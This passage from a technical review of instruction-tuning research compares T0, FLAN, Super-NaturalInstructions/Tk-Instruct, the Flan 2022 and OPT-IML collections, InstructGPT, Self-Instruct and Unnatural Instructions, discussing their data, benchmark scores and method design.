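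Webson and colleagues also trained on more datasets. T0+ adds 10 that GPT-3's developers had used as tests, and T0++ adds 6 more from SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. This left five inference datasets that none of the three models had trained on. T0++ had a higher median than T0 on all five, but the range narrowed on only one dataset from T0 to T0+ and on two from T0+ to T0++. In the full results, T0+ had a lower median than T0 on three of the five datasets, falling from 81 to 65 on RTE, which contradicts Webson and colleagues' statement that the median rose at each step. The datasets added for T0+ were mostly question-answering datasets, so the effect of more data may depend on the kind of data.

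### FLAN and the size of the model

FLAN came out about a month before T0. Wei and colleagues, at Google, wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets, up to three of which reversed the task, and used them to tune a 137-billion-parameter base model. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task and trained a separate model for each group they tested, leaving that group out of the training data. They also removed paraphrase identification from training whenever they tested inference, which made them stricter about similar tasks than Webson and colleagues. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. T0, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as FLAN, did better than FLAN on RTE and CB, about as well on StoryCloze and COPA, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande.

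The two papers report different results for small models. Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning at five sizes and found that it helped at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered scores on held-out tasks at 8 billion and below. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for following new instructions. But T0 improved a great deal at 11 billion parameters, and even the 3-billion-parameter version beat the larger untuned T5 on eight of the 11 datasets in the table, five of them by more than a point. BART, with only 140 million parameters, had also gained from Natural Instructions.

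Webson and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is T5's early training on filling in missing text, which had often worked better than left-to-right prediction as preparation for fine-tuning. The other is that P3's prompts vary more in length and style than FLAN's. They tested neither, and their results count against the second, since a single prompt per dataset produced most of the gain.

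The models' scores before tuning may also explain part of the disagreement. Untuned T5 scored close to chance on nearly every dataset, so tuning could hardly make it worse. Wei and colleagues tested their untuned 137-billion-parameter model with prompts written for GPT-3, which suit a model that continues text, and it scored 79.5 on StoryCloze and 90 on COPA. If their smaller models also started well above chance, tuning had more room to lower their scores.

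HellaSwag shows that an instruction can interfere with an ability the model already has. Each question describes a scene, such as a man clearing snow from a car, and offers four ways for the text to continue. Wei and colleagues noticed that tuning did little for tasks like this, where the model only has to continue a text, and suggested that an instruction is largely redundant there. With instructions, T0's median score was 33.65%. When Webson and colleagues gave it only the opening of the text and compared the probabilities of the four endings, it scored 57.93%, about the same as FLAN. Removing the instruction made little difference on Winogrande, where T0 scored 62.15% without one. T0 had evidently kept much of T5's ability to judge a likely continuation, but even after training on dozens of tasks it could not use that ability when a prompt asked for it.

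### Prompts written after the data

Crowdworkers had the guidelines in Natural Instructions before they wrote their responses, so a rule in the guidelines usually had some effect on the output. P3's contributors started from finished outputs and wrote prompts to fit them. These prompts are much shorter than the guidelines and rarely include warnings or rules about what to avoid. Most are about as brief as FLAN's instructions, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge are typically a single sentence, unlike the detailed instructions that crowdworkers receive.

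A request written after the output can contain a requirement that the output doesn't meet. P3's prompts for a dataset of news articles with highlights include one that asks for an outline, one that asks for the main points "in 2 or 3 sentences", and one that asks for the points the stock market could react to. For any given article, all three have the same highlights as their target, regardless of the highlights' length or relevance to investors. The loss rewards a model for producing the same text each time, so these records train it to treat three different requests as one. This is useful when the prompts are paraphrases, but when they differ in a constraint, it may teach the model to ignore the constraint. Neither Webson and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested for this, and their main tests could not have detected it because they used a fixed set of answers to choose from.

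P3 has several wordings per task, so researchers can use it to study how much the wording matters, which is an advantage over Natural Instructions. Webson and colleagues claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks and that the training works. They declined to endorse the view, held by most researchers at the time, that prompts helped because models learned to read them as descriptions of the task. They cited studies that had questioned whether the meaning of a prompt matters much.

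An experiment with FLAN gives some support to both views. Wei and colleagues trained one model on inputs and outputs alone and another with a tag in front of each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". Tested with instructions on four groups of held-out tasks, the first model averaged 37.3 and the second 46.6, while FLAN, which was trained on natural instructions, averaged 55.2. Natural instructions therefore helped, but a tag that only named the task and dataset provided about half of the benefit.

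Orlanski tested the 3-billion-parameter T0 with prompts meant for other tasks. He standardized the slots in 95 prompts so that each could be filled with examples from any of eight datasets. On seven of the eight, the best results came from prompts written for a different task. T0's median accuracy on RTE was 61.4 with RTE's own prompts, 59.6 with no prompt wording, and 73.3 with prompts written for mathematics problems. Prompts that listed the permitted answers did better, with a median rank of 33 out of 95 compared with 52 for the rest. This resembles the result for BART on classification, where the definition probably helped by supplying the labels. The small T0 scored close to chance on several of these datasets, including ANLI, so the order of the prompts there may be luck. The RTE result is harder to dismiss, because a 12-point gap in favour of the wrong task's prompts is difficult to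 explain if the model was using them as task descriptions.

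## 2022: Super-NaturalInstructions, the merged collections, and the distance from what users ask

P3 covers many tasks with short prompts, while Natural Instructions has full definitions but only 61 tasks. In April 2022, Wang and colleagues released Super-NaturalInstructions, which has full definitions for 1,616 tasks. They used it to train a model called Tk-Instruct, which outscored OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT on tasks left out of Tk-Instruct's training. Yet OpenAI had reported in March that people strongly preferred InstructGPT to models trained on FLAN or P3 data. Both results can hold because the two tests contain very different requests.

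### How 88 people built 1,616 tasks

Wang and colleagues put out a public call for tasks, and 88 people contributed, some as part of a class project at Arizona State University. Contributors could take a task from a published dataset or from an intermediate step of a crowdsourcing project, such as rating the quality of questions. They could also invent one, as long as they could explain it to an average person in a few sentences. The invented tasks include comparing numbers and finding the longest palindrome in a string.

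Contributors submitted each task as a file on GitHub. A program checked that the file had the required fields, contained no duplicate instances and did not use one label far more than the others. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instruction to judge whether an average speaker of the language could do the task from it. The review usually took four to six rounds over several days. Three crowdworkers then pointed out typos and unclear wording in each English task, and one of the paper's authors revised the definition. The team skipped this last step for other languages because good crowdworkers were hard to find.

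The schema is simpler than the one in Natural Instructions. It merges the old definition, "things to avoid" and "emphasis and caution" fields into a single definition and drops the title and prompt. It keeps the positive and negative examples, each with a short explanation. In one task, the model must decide whether a line from a negotiation over camping supplies contains small talk. A positive example gives "Yes" for a speaker who wishes the other a wonderful trip. A negative example gives the wrong answer, "Yes", for "My item is food too", with the explanation that this line only moves the negotiation forward. Definitions average 57 words, compared with 25 for P3's prompts and 8 for FLAN's.

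The collection has about 5 million instances in 55 languages, and its tasks fall into 76 types. Translation, with 394 tasks, and question answering, with 200, together make up more than a third of the tasks. Twelve types, including poem writing, have only one task each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tasks call for short responses.

### Tk-Instruct against InstructGPT

For testing, the team set aside 12 types with 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. After they removed training tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task, 757 English tasks remained. They started from T5, the model family behind T0. Each prompt contained the definition, two positive examples and the new input, and the model had to write its answer instead of choosing from a list.

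The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the English test tasks. The last column shows how often crowdworkers rated an output at least as good as the dataset's own answer, in a smaller check on 60 of those tasks.

| Model or method | Parameters | ROUGE-L | At least as good as the dataset's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | – | 14.2 | 15.2% |
| Copying an example's output | – | 28.5 | – |
| T5, untuned | 11B | 30.2 | – |
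| T0 | 11B | 32.3 | 40.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 45.0 | – |
| InstructGPT | 175B | 52.1 | 64.6% |
| Tk-Instruct | 3B | 54.3 | 64.1% |
| Tk-Instruct | 11B | 62.0 | 76.9% |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 11B | 74.3 | – |

The larger Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points with a sixteenth of the parameters. To save money, the team tested InstructGPT on 20 instances per task, compared with up to 100 for Tk-Instruct, but that still comes to more than 2,000 instances over 119 tasks. They could not tell whether OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on any of the test tasks. Such training would have helped InstructGPT, so it can't explain why Tk-Instruct won.

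A multilingual version of Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by a wider margin on the 35 non-English tasks, 66.1 to 52.8. But copying the output of one of the examples, which ignores the input entirely, scored 50.3 on those tasks, only 2.5 points below InstructGPT.

Tk-Instruct's lead in English depended on the kind of answer required. It led by an average of 12 points on the eight of 12 task types that call for a label, a word or a phrase taken from the input. It led by only 2 to 6 points on the other four, which require the model to compose text (rewriting questions, writing titles, describing data in sentences and correcting grammar). Grammar correction barely separates the models, since copying the input scores 87, InstructGPT 86 and Tk-Instruct 88.

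T0 did only slightly better than untuned T5, despite training on dozens of datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because P3's prompts are too different from their own task definitions.

### Tasks, instances and model size

The team trained the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. It scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757, a gain of about 2.3 points for each doubling. Adding more instances of each task helped much less. The score peaked at 54.7 with 64 instances per task, then stayed between 53 and 54 as the number grew. At 64 instances each, the 757 tasks provide about 48,000 training examples, around 1% of those in the whole collection.

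Model size also made a large difference. When trained on all the English tasks, the smallest T5 scored 40.1 and the largest 62.0. The middle size scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks, so training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model.

Large gains would still require many more tasks. T5 trained directly on the test tasks scored 12.3 points higher than Tk-Instruct. If each doubling of the number of training tasks kept adding 2.3 points, closing that gap would take around 30,000 tasks. This rough extrapolation suggests why researchers first pooled their existing collections and then had language models write new tasks.

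### Merging the collections

Google's Hyung Won Chung and colleagues introduced the Flan 2022 collection in October 2022. It combines the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with some reasoning, dialogue and programming data, for a total of 1,836 tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) then tested which of its design choices mattered. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Meta merged eight collections, including the same three, into one with 1,991 tasks and used it to tune OPT, a family of base models similar to GPT-3.

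The same dataset often appears in several collections with different wording. In COPA, for example, the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. One instance gives the premise "The terrorist set off the bomb" and two possible effects: the bomb exploded, or someone deactivated it.

| Collection | What it adds to the premise and the two options | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
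| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task, with the rule that the answer must be "1" or "2" | 1 |
| P3 | "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative." | The bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | "What is the effect?" and the heading "OPTIONS" | The bomb exploded. |
| CrossFit | No instruction | The bomb exploded. |

A model trained on one collection therefore learns that collection's conventions as well as its tasks. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each collection and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 35.6 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4 after FLAN, 46.1 after P3 and 50.3 after the merged collection. Super-NaturalInstructions led to the lowest score even though it had far more tasks than FLAN or P3 and had produced the best model on its own test.

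Combining the collections in their natural proportions would have made Super-NaturalInstructions the source of 71% of OPT-IML's training examples and FLAN the source of only 5%, so both teams gave Super-NaturalInstructions a weight of 25%. Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from an evenly weighted mixture. The MMLU score fell from 47.3 to 44.7 without the part of P3 that FLAN lacks, to 45.7 without FLAN, and to 46.8 without Super-NaturalInstructions. The number of tasks in a collection is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to a mixture, and the gain per doubling that Wang and colleagues measured may not apply to tests in another style.

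The merged collections are very similar. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022. But an 11-billion-parameter T5 tuned on Flan 2022 scored 53.7 on MMLU, compared with 49.1 for the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML. The base models differ, and T5 was pretrained on over five times as much text. Longpre and colleagues suspect that prompt formatting mattered a lot too, but neither team measured these effects separately.

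### Mixing prompts with and without examples

Because Tk-Instruct's training prompts always included two examples, the model came to depend on them. When Iyer and colleagues retested the 11-billion-parameter version on three of its test categories, it scored 65.3 with two examples, 58.4 with five and 46.1 with none. Wang and colleagues had found a larger drop in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of examples without definitions. It scored 49.3 on prompts of that kind and 22.4 when given only a definition.

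This matters in practice because people usually say what they want without giving examples. Flan 2022 therefore mixes zero-shot prompts, which have no examples, with few-shot prompts, which have two, three or five. It also includes step-by-step answers from nine reasoning datasets that, according to *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, come with written-out reasoning.

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, each without one ingredient. The reasoning columns show average results across five datasets, mostly mathematical word problems, with prompts that ask for the reasoning steps.

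| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Reasoning, zero-shot | Reasoning, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| No step-by-step answers | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 23.5 |

Few-shot prompts in the training data raised the few-shot MMLU score by nearly 14 points and the zero-shot score by 3. In a separate experiment, making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot results. The best mixtures contained anywhere from 10% to 90% few-shot prompts, so the exact proportion doesn't seem to matter much. But the paper's statement that mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts helps in every setting is too strong, because on the reasoning datasets the zero-shot score was 3 points higher without few-shot training.

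Step-by-step answers helped on all four measures, including MMLU, but reversed tasks made the largest difference to MMLU. Iyer and colleagues had removed reversed prompts from their collection because such prompts made tasks hard to categorize, which may have weakened their models.

The two teams agree that step-by-step data helps. In OPT-IML, making it 1% of the training mixture gave the largest overall gain, and scores on unseen reasoning tasks rose from 12 to 32. Other tasks, such as word analogies, also improved, but higher proportions began to reduce some of these gains.

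They disagree about whether to include examples in training prompts. Iyer and colleagues tried a mixture in which only 7.5% of training prompts had examples, and the model got worse at using examples. When the test prompt had five, its score on word analogies fell from 55.9 to 36.5, and on reasoning from 18.3 to 3.3. The model often no longer followed the required output format, or gave a short answer when the examples showed full reasoning. The team left prompts with examples out of the final training, although versions trained on them had scored 2 to 3 points higher on MMLU and another difficult set of tests.

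A likely cause of the disagreement is the separator between examples. OPT-IML's prompts always used the same three line breaks, and changing them at test time greatly reduced the problem. Flan 2022 varies the separators and the position of the instruction, so a model is less likely to depend on one layout. The amount of few-shot data can't explain the disagreement, since 7.5% is within the range where Longpre and colleagues saw a benefit.

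Iyer and colleagues also tried adding ordinary conversations, at just 0.5% of the mixture. The zero-shot score fell from 58.9 to 51.9 on detecting stereotypes and from 17.2 to 10.4 on word analogies, again because the model strayed from the required format. They dropped the conversations, which was sensible for tests that demand an exact word or phrase, but many people want a model that can hold a conversation.

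### What OpenAI's customers asked for

OpenAI could see what people wanted because customers were already sending requests to early versions of InstructGPT on its website. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort a sample of these by type:

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
| Answering a question from general knowledge | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
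| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarizing | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Answering a question from a given text or options | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

A typical request might be for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, or for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in research collections, made up about 18%. Around a quarter of the requests contained an explicit constraint.

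The training had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote responses to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. Contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, InstructGPT responded to 31,000 prompts, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Contractors wrote almost 90% of the prompts in the first step, basing some on uses that people had described when applying for access. Customers wrote most of the prompts in the second step and all of those in the third.

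For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and another on about a million from the data behind T0++. Contractors judging responses to customers' requests preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model 79% of the time. Both models beat plain GPT-3, but did only about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

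These figures overstate the effect of the data, because InstructGPT also had the ranking and reinforcement steps. A fairer comparison uses the model from the end of the first step, which, like the other two, had only supervised fine-tuning. Contractors preferred the FLAN-tuned model to it 30% of the time and the T0-tuned model 27% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call the research-tuned models "slightly worse", but this understates the gap, since those models lost at least 70% of the comparisons. The three models shared a base and a training method, so the difference must come mainly from the data. The raters preferred the model trained on 13,000 prompts with responses written for the purpose to models trained on a million research examples.

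Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Research datasets favour tasks that a program can score easily, which rules out most of the writing that customers want. They also lack variety in the kinds of input that interest real users. A model can be trained on thousands of film reviews with sentiment labels without being trained to write a letter to a landlord.

### Why each model won its own test

Scoring explains only part of the difference between the two papers' results. Wang and colleagues mostly counted overlapping words, while Ouyang and colleagues asked people, but people also favoured Tk-Instruct on the research tasks. Crowdworkers rated 77% of its outputs at least as good as the dataset's answer, compared with 65% for InstructGPT. The scoring method did affect the ranking of the small Tk-Instruct, which beat InstructGPT by 2 points on ROUGE-L but fell slightly behind it with the crowdworkers.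 Because the crowdworkers compared outputs with the datasets' own answers, a model that had learned to answer in that style probably had an advantage in their ratings too.

The requests themselves explain more of the difference. Tk-Instruct was trained on 757 tasks in exactly the same format as the test, most of which called for short answers. Its lead was smallest on tasks that required composing text, which is most of what OpenAI's customers wanted. InstructGPT was trained mainly on the kinds of request customers made, which hurt its performance on some research datasets. At first, reinforcement learning made it worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing sentence endings in HellaSwag and translating French into English. Including some ordinary pretraining text in that step recovered much of the lost performance, but InstructGPT remained behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension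 datasets.

The test on which Tk-Instruct beat OpenAI's model measures whether a model can take a definition and two examples of an unfamiliar research task and produce the expected answer. Yizhong Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors, later described the result as generalization "at the task level" (Wang (2025), in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*). This ability is useful, and researchers can easily measure it across a hundred tasks. But a high score is almost no evidence that a model can write good stories, emails or advice, because the test contains hardly any. The result also doesn't prove that the public data were better than OpenAI's, since the two models started from different base models.

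OpenAI's test shows which responses people prefer for real customer requests, and its three fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 allow a fair comparison of training data. The test doesn't show how much of that preference came from following the instruction, because raters also considered truthfulness and harm, and had to guess what each customer wanted. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees. Neither team tested Tk-Instruct on requests like these, but in December 2022 the Self-Instruct researchers wrote 252 test instructions based on what users might ask.

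## December 2022: Self-Instruct, a model that writes its own training data

University researchers lacked the customers and paid contractors who supplied OpenAI with realistic requests. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) instead had GPT-3 write about 52,000 instructions with inputs and responses, for about $600, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data.

### How the algorithm works

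The process starts from a pool of 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one instance. Only 25 are classification tasks. The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the tasks without consulting existing datasets. Examples include turning down a job offer by email, sorting a list of numbers and naming home exercises that reduce belly fat.

To get new instructions, a program draws eight from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It puts them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list and stops before number 16 at the latest, so one query yields up to seven instructions. The method relies on a base model's tendency to follow one request with more requests, which is useless to most users.

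Next, GPT-3 identifies which new instructions describe classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small, fixed set of answers. The prompt contains 31 labeled examples from the seed tasks, followed by the new instruction and the question "Is it classification?"

For tasks that aren't classification, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. Given an instruction to make a sentence more professional, for example, it writes a clumsy sentence and then rewrites it. If the instruction needs no input, GPT-3 writes only the output.

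This order worked badly for classification. When the instruction was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without errors, and a model trained on such records could do well by always answering "correct". Self-Instruct therefore reverses the order for these tasks, so that GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one, such as a sentence about a lovely day for "positive" and a complaint about a film for "negative".

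A program then removes bad records using simple rules. It drops instructions that are very long or very short, and instructions that contain words like "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 could only process text. It also drops outputs that repeat the input, duplicate instances, and instances that give the same input different outputs. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the process repeats.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the generated instances for two passes, which cost $338. They computed the loss only on the output and varied the layout of the prompt, for instance by sometimes leaving out the word "Task:".

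### A filter for new wording

Without some check for novelty, the pool would fill up with near-copies. Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L for this. For two instructions of *m* and *n* words whose longest shared sequence has *L* words, the score simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about autumn", which has five words:

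| New instruction | Words | Shared sequence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about autumn leaves | 7 | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | Rejected |
| Write a poem about winter | 5 | 4 | 8/10 = 0.80 | Rejected |
| Write a letter about autumn to a friend | 8 | 4 | 8/13 = 0.62 | Kept |
| Compose some verses on the fall season | 7 | 0 | 0 | Kept |

The filter compares only the wording of instructions. The last instruction asks for the same thing as the one in the pool, but it passes because the two have no words in common. The filter also rejects "Translate the sentence into German" if "Translate the sentence into French" is already in the pool, because the two score 0.80, even though they are different tasks. The number of instructions that Self-Instruct produced is therefore a count of different wordings, and is not comparable to the 1,616 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions.

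The 0.7 threshold also wastes much of the model's output. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that it discards about half of the generated instructions, compared with roughly 20% for a cutoff of 0.85. Other papers compare meanings instead of words. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes a test for Russian-speaking models, converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and removes instructions whose lists are too similar. This should catch the poem about the fall season, though it might well reject the German translation too. The word-overlap rule is still used, probably because it is easy to run. *SeRL* (2025), for example, uses the same 0.7 cutoff in a reinforcement learning method.

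### What GPT-3 wrote

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. About 22% of the instructions were for classification, and 44% of the instances had no input. The instructions averaged 16 words and the outputs 19. The subject matter was varied. Wang and colleagues looked for the main verb and object of each instruction, as in "write a story", and found that the 20 most common verbs, each paired with up to four of its most common objects, covered only 14% of the collection.

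One of the researchers then checked 200 instructions, with one instance for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. Only 54% of the records were valid in every field. Here are some of the records they published, shortened:

| Instruction and input | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Describe your favorite video game using only verbs. Input: The Legend of Zelda | Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat | Valid |
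| Explain how to tie shoelaces to someone who has never done it. | Make a loop, pull the other end through, wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end. | Valid |
| What is your salary? | Python code that returns a stored salary | Wrong output |
| Identify the person with the highest salary. Input: six people with five numbers each | Highest salary | Wrong input and output |
| Write a story of at least ten sentences, picking a word from the given list for each. (No list) | A long story about people who move to a new planet | Wrong input, correct output |

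The 54% figure seems too high. The second row passed even though nobody could tie a shoe by following its advice. In the last row, the annotator accepted the story even though the list it was supposed to draw on doesn't exist. Training on that record encourages a model to continue when information is missing and to ignore a constraint it can't meet. One such record would have little effect, but about a fifth of the inputs in the sample were unsuitable.

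### Scores on the research tasks

The first test used the 119 English test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The models received each task's definition but no examples. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 instances of T0's training data and on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. InstructGPT-001 is an early version of InstructGPT that OpenAI tuned on responses written by people.

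| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 with T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 with Super-NaturalInstructions data | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions data | 51.6 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on data it had generated itself raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9, within a point of InstructGPT-001. That is a striking gain given that barely half of the data was valid. But Super-NaturalInstructions had already reported 45.0 for GPT-3 on the same tasks when the prompt included two examples. Although the two studies differ in other details, GPT-3 could evidently do much of this work before fine-tuning.

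The researchers read the outputs of the model before fine-tuning and found irrelevant, repetitive text that did not stop, and they had set no stopping rule for the test. ROUGE-L scores such outputs very low. If the right answer is one word and the model writes it followed by 99 others, recall is 1 but precision is 1/100, and the score is about 2 out of 100. A large part of the 33 points therefore probably came from learning to give a short response and end it, which a model can learn even from records with wrong answers.

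The last two rows of the table are a better measure of what the generated tasks contribute, because both models had learned to answer in the expected form. Adding Self-Instruct data to Super-NaturalInstructions data raised the score by 2 points.

### The 252 user-oriented instructions

For the second test, some of the researchers wrote 252 instructions, with one instance each, for areas where people might use a language model, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of these writers then graded the models' responses from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid), without knowing which model had written which response. They agreed only moderately on the exact grade, but well on whether a response was acceptable, meaning an A or a B.

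GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data produced acceptable responses almost as often as InstructGPT-001, with a gap of 5 percentage points. It clearly beat the versions of GPT-3 trained on T0 data and Super-NaturalInstructions data. This reverses part of the first result, where the Super-NaturalInstructions version scored almost 10 points higher than the Self-Instruct version. The three GPT-3 versions share a base model and had training sets of broadly similar size, so the results support what OpenAI's comparison had suggested earlier that year, that research tasks prepare models poorly for the requests people make.

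The test somewhat favours Self-Instruct, because the same small group wrote the seed tasks, wrote the test and graded the answers. On average, a seed instruction's closest match scored 0.34 in ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, among the test's 252 instructions and 0.21 among the research tasks, although the research definitions are so long that they would score lower anyway.

The individual responses show that the standard was modest. The tuned GPT-3 earned an A for a list of pros and cons of remote working. When asked to write a ticket (a short work order used by software teams) about getting a new employee settled, it wrote an email from a confused employee to a manager and got a D. It got another D when asked to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration, because it returned the sentence almost unchanged. Later versions of InstructGPT did far better on the same test.

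Wang and colleagues also varied the amount and quality of the data. Performance on the 252 instructions rose with the number of generated instructions up to about 16,000 and then nearly levelled off, so more than two thirds of the collection added very little. They then kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger, already tuned model rewrite the outputs. Training on the rewritten outputs raised performance by 10 points. At that size, the quality of the outputs limited performance far more than the number of instructions did.

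That experiment used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This is not strictly self-instruction, but it was the version that became widely used. Stanford's Alpaca used the same approach in 2023.

### Unnatural Instructions

In the same month, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) described *Unnatural Instructions*, a dataset written by text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. They took 15 examples from the Super-NaturalInstructions training set and divided them into five groups of three. Each prompt contained one group, and the model wrote a fourth example. It wrote the instruction and input with a lot of randomness, for variety, and then the output with none, for accuracy.

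| | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written seeds | 175 new tasks | 15 research tasks |
| Writer | GPT-3, untuned | text-davinci-002, tuned |
| Size | 82,439 instances | 68,478 examples, or 240,670 with rewordings |
| Check for novelty | ROUGE-L below 0.7 | Exact duplicates and copies of the prompt removed |
| Fully correct in a sample of 200 | 54% | 56.5% |

The tuned model's output was correct only slightly more often than GPT-3's, although different people checked the two and may have applied different standards. The data was varied despite the weak filter. The 200 sampled examples covered 117 tasks, from correcting recipes to judging the design of an experiment.

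Honovich and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on these data and, for comparison, on an equal number of human-made examples. LMentry is a test of elementary language skills, and BIG-bench Hard is a set of difficult tasks that they tried in two formats.

| Test | 64,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions | 64,000 from Unnatural Instructions | All 240,670, with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
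| Super-NaturalInstructions | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| Six of T0's held-out datasets | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, question format | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

The generated data matched or beat the human-made data on every test except the one that shares its format with the human-made data. For the last column, text-davinci-002 reworded each instruction in a couple of looser ways, such as "What is the punchline to the following joke?" These rewordings raised the score in three rows, lowered it on Super-NaturalInstructions and made no difference in the question format. T0 and FLAN had gained much less from varied wording. Rewording may have helped more here because all 15 seeds came from one collection, so without it the model was trained on only one style.

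Each generated task had a separate field stating what the output had to look like, for example that it must be "True" or "False". In the seed examples, this field repeated a requirement already in the instruction. When the researchers hid the field from text-davinci-002 as it generated the outputs, a T5 trained on 2,000 of the results scored 43.9 instead of 46.9. Apparently, text-davinci-002 missed some format requirements unless the prompt stated them twice.

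T5 scored 48.7 when trained on 2,000 examples written entirely by text-davinci-002. The score fell to 44.2 when plain GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote the outputs, and to 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well. GPT-3's outputs often began with the right answer and then became repetitive.

This seems to contradict Self-Instruct, whose outputs all came from plain GPT-3. The likely reason is a small difference in how GPT-3 was prompted and stopped. Honovich and colleagues gave it a single task followed by "Output:", with nothing to indicate where the answer should end. The Self-Instruct prompt contained a series of finished examples, and the program stopped GPT-3 as soon as it began the next "Task:", so GPT-3 could produce usable answers without having to end them itself.

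In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B as writers of training data. The base model's data were usually more varied and the tuned model's usually more realistic. When each model wrote 500 messages for online discussion groups on 20 topics, the base model covered 19 topics and the tuned one 14. Each also wrote 1,000 school mathematics problems for training a small model. The small model solved 17.8% of real test problems after training on the tuned model's data, about 22% after training on the base model's, and 29.8% after training on the base model's problems as corrected by the tuned model. The base model's better result conflicts with the advantage that text-davinci-002, a tuned model, had over GPT-3 at writing tasks. Perhaps variety matters more when every record is a problem of the same kind, or perhaps companies now tune their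 models more heavily.

Honovich and colleagues paid about two cents per generated example and estimated that a human-made one would cost 50 cents or more. This saves money for whoever buys the data, but text-davinci-002 could write good outputs only because OpenAI had already tuned it. Their title's claim of "(almost) no human labor" therefore leaves out the people whose work went into that tuning. Self-Instruct was less dependent on earlier tuning because it used a base model to generate its data.

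### How much the wrong answers matter

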